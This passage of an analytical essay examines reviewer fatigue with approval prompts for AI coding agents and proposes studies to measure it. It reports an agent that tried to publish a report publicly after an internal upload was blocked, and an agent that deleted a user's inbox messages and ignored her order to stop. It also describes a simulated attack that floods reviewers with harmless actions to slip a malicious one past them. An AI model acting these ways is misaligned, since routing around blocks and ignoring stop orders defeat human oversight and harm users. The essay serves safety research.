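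Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and chose the curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people. The results also depend on where the dangerous actions fall in the queue. Turan reports that 57% of them got through a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw everything, but the formula implies that about 51% would have got through if they had been spread evenly.

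Another reasonable fatigue curve would lead to different advice. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulated people sharing image-classification tasks with an AI system. The simulated reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one example, it rises from 90% to 100% and later falls to 70%. A designer who believed this curve might begin a session with a few easy reviews, which in Turan's model would only use up capacity. Zhang and colleagues based the curve's general shape on psychological research, but their reviewers were simulated too.

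#### What the tester data add

Anthropic's experiment measured how many dangerous commands testers caught, and early in a session it was only about 17%. This contradicts Turan's starting assumption that a fresh reviewer would catch them all, though Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The testers' result looks even worse because the commands they saw were clearly dangerous, and so easier to judge than Turan's actions.

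Whether an inverted U appears at the testers' level of attention depends on why their catch rate fell. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, five of them dangerous, and an automated check picks out 50 that include four of the five. A person who reviewed only those 50 and caught 17% of the dangerous actions would stop 0.68 on average. Suppose instead that the person reviewed all 100 in random order, catching 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5% of those in the rest. They would then stop 0.55 on average, so reviewing more would be less safe.

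But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. If each person's catch rate stays at 13.6% throughout, the person who sees 50 actions stops 0.54 dangerous ones and the person who sees all 100 stops 0.68. This reverses the advice, though both versions are consistent with the published data.

The tester data also aren't enough to establish a capacity or the shape of the decline, because Anthropic reports only the rate early on and the rate after at least 50 prompts. Those two rates could fit a steady decline, a rapid early decline or a sudden drop at the 40th prompt. Each tester saw one dangerous command in one session, so the data don't show whether a break restores attention or what happens after months of use.

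### What is new with language models

Unlike a drug order, which stays the same when an alert flags it, a coding agent reacts when a user or an automated reviewer blocks an action. It often tries another route, which may or may not be safer. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

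The number of approval prompts in a session depends partly on how the user answered earlier ones. Someone who denies many actions may see more prompts because the agent keeps proposing alternatives. A simple comparison could then suggest that people stay attentive despite seeing many prompts, when their carefulness may have led to the extra prompts. Reweighting by the number of prompts would be unsafe because Pearl and Bareinboim's warning about variables that the treatment changes applies here.

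A confirmation prompt may also never appear if the model is only instructed to ask and nothing enforces the instruction. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A study of prompts people ignored wouldn't include this failure.

#### Attackers who can create prompts

Because agents read web pages and files that strangers wrote, an attacker may be able to influence which approval prompts the user sees. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire out the reviewer. Under a cautious policy that asked the user to approve 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that asked for approval of only 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless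 actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under both policies.

The closest precedent for language-model guardrails is in security operations centres, where attackers can set off false alarms to hide an intrusion, deliberately changing the share of alerts that deserve action. A hospital can assume that this share depends on its patients and software, because patients do not trigger useless drug alerts to wear doctors down.

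Tiring people out may not be worth an attacker's effort, however. If real developers resemble Anthropic's testers, about 83% would approve a dangerous command early in a session, and flooding them with prompts would raise that to about 95%. Turan's attacker gains much more because the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first.

#### Refusals without a switch

Override rates don't apply to a hosted chatbot's refusals, because the user has no button for going ahead. A hospital's hard stop or the seat-belt interlock is a closer comparison, but neither fits well. A doctor can't get past a hard stop by rewording the order, while a chatbot may answer a request that is reworded or even just repeated. Chatbot users can also switch to a competitor's website in seconds, whereas drivers who hated the interlock had already bought the car.

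Refusals, unlike seat-belt buzzers, are meant to turn some people away. Estimates of abandonment based on older controls could therefore misrepresent the effect of refusals even if they correctly predicted how many people would leave.

### Should designers borrow older estimates?

A company about to release a guardrail has to assume something about how people will respond. The best argument for using existing estimates from other controls is that even an imperfect estimate is better than an unstated guess. It can show whether a planned number of prompts is unreasonable, and it helps researchers decide how many people a trial needs.

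Carrying over a precise figure from a respected study can discourage people from measuring anything themselves and lead them to the wrong remedy. Most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue doesn't explain all their mistakes. A company that blamed fatigue alone might only cut the number of prompts, when it would also need clearer prompts or a control that doesn't depend on the user's attention.

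One compromise is to treat the old estimate as a small amount of earlier data. The interlock's abandonment hazard was very roughly 0.06% per start. Suppose a company counts this as if it came from 1,000 prompts, then runs a pilot in which 20 users switch off the control over 5,000 prompts, a hazard of 0.4% per prompt. The combined estimate is 0.34%, and the forecast is that 39% of users will switch off the control within 144 prompts. If the company had counted the interlock estimate as 100,000 prompts, the combined estimate would be 0.08% and the forecast only 10%, because the interlock estimate would far outweigh the pilot data.

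The smaller weight on findings from other controls is easier to defend, because the conditions they were studied under match those of language-model guardrails poorly. A company could reasonably assume that effects run in the same direction and use the numbers to plan a trial, but it should drop those numbers once it has a few dozen observations of its own.

### A study that would replace the borrowed estimates

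Turan proposes fitting the fatigue curve to data from real reviewers, beginning with a small pilot. A fuller study could proceed in stages, using a cheap experiment to settle the direction before running an expensive one.

The researchers would replay recorded sessions to count the prompts each design produces, then choose two designs with widely different counts. Many teams would first have to start keeping records, since only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

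A laboratory study could measure attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment and randomizing when each tester sees the dangerous command. With about 110 testers in an early group and 110 in a late group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% in the share who catch the command. Distinguishing a steady decline from a sudden late drop would take about 520 testers per group. Halfway through, the catch rate would be 11% if the decline were steady and still 17% if the drop came late.

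The researchers should also record how often testers deny harmless actions, since otherwise someone who denies everything would score perfectly. Bringing some testers back the next day would show whether their attention recovers.

A study could follow volunteer developers on real projects and randomly assign them to see many prompts or few. Each group would then be randomly split between prompts that always look the same and prompts whose appearance changes. If changing the appearance helps while the number of prompts stays the same, habituation is probably part of the problem. If people do better with fewer prompts regardless of appearance, overload is more likely.

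The researchers could occasionally show each volunteer a simulated dangerous command that does nothing if approved. Testing 500 developers once a week for 12 weeks would produce 6,000 answers. But frequent tests could make people more vigilant, so some volunteers should see only one or two over the 12 weeks. The study should also track switch-offs, broad allow rules and departures for at least several months, and ask people who leave why.

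Before repeating the trial at another company or with another agent, the researchers would publish a forecast of the results, reweighted for differences such as developers' experience with agents. If the forecast was accurate, they would have some evidence that the estimate transfers. If it was wrong, comparing the results group by group could show which assumption had failed. They would have to rerun a smaller version of the trial after any major change to the agent or its prompts.

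Refusals need a separate trial, in which the provider could randomly vary how a chatbot handles borderline requests whose answers would do little harm, for example by refusing some outright and partly answering others. The provider would then track whether people came back over the next few months and ask a sample of them what they had wanted and where else they had looked for it.
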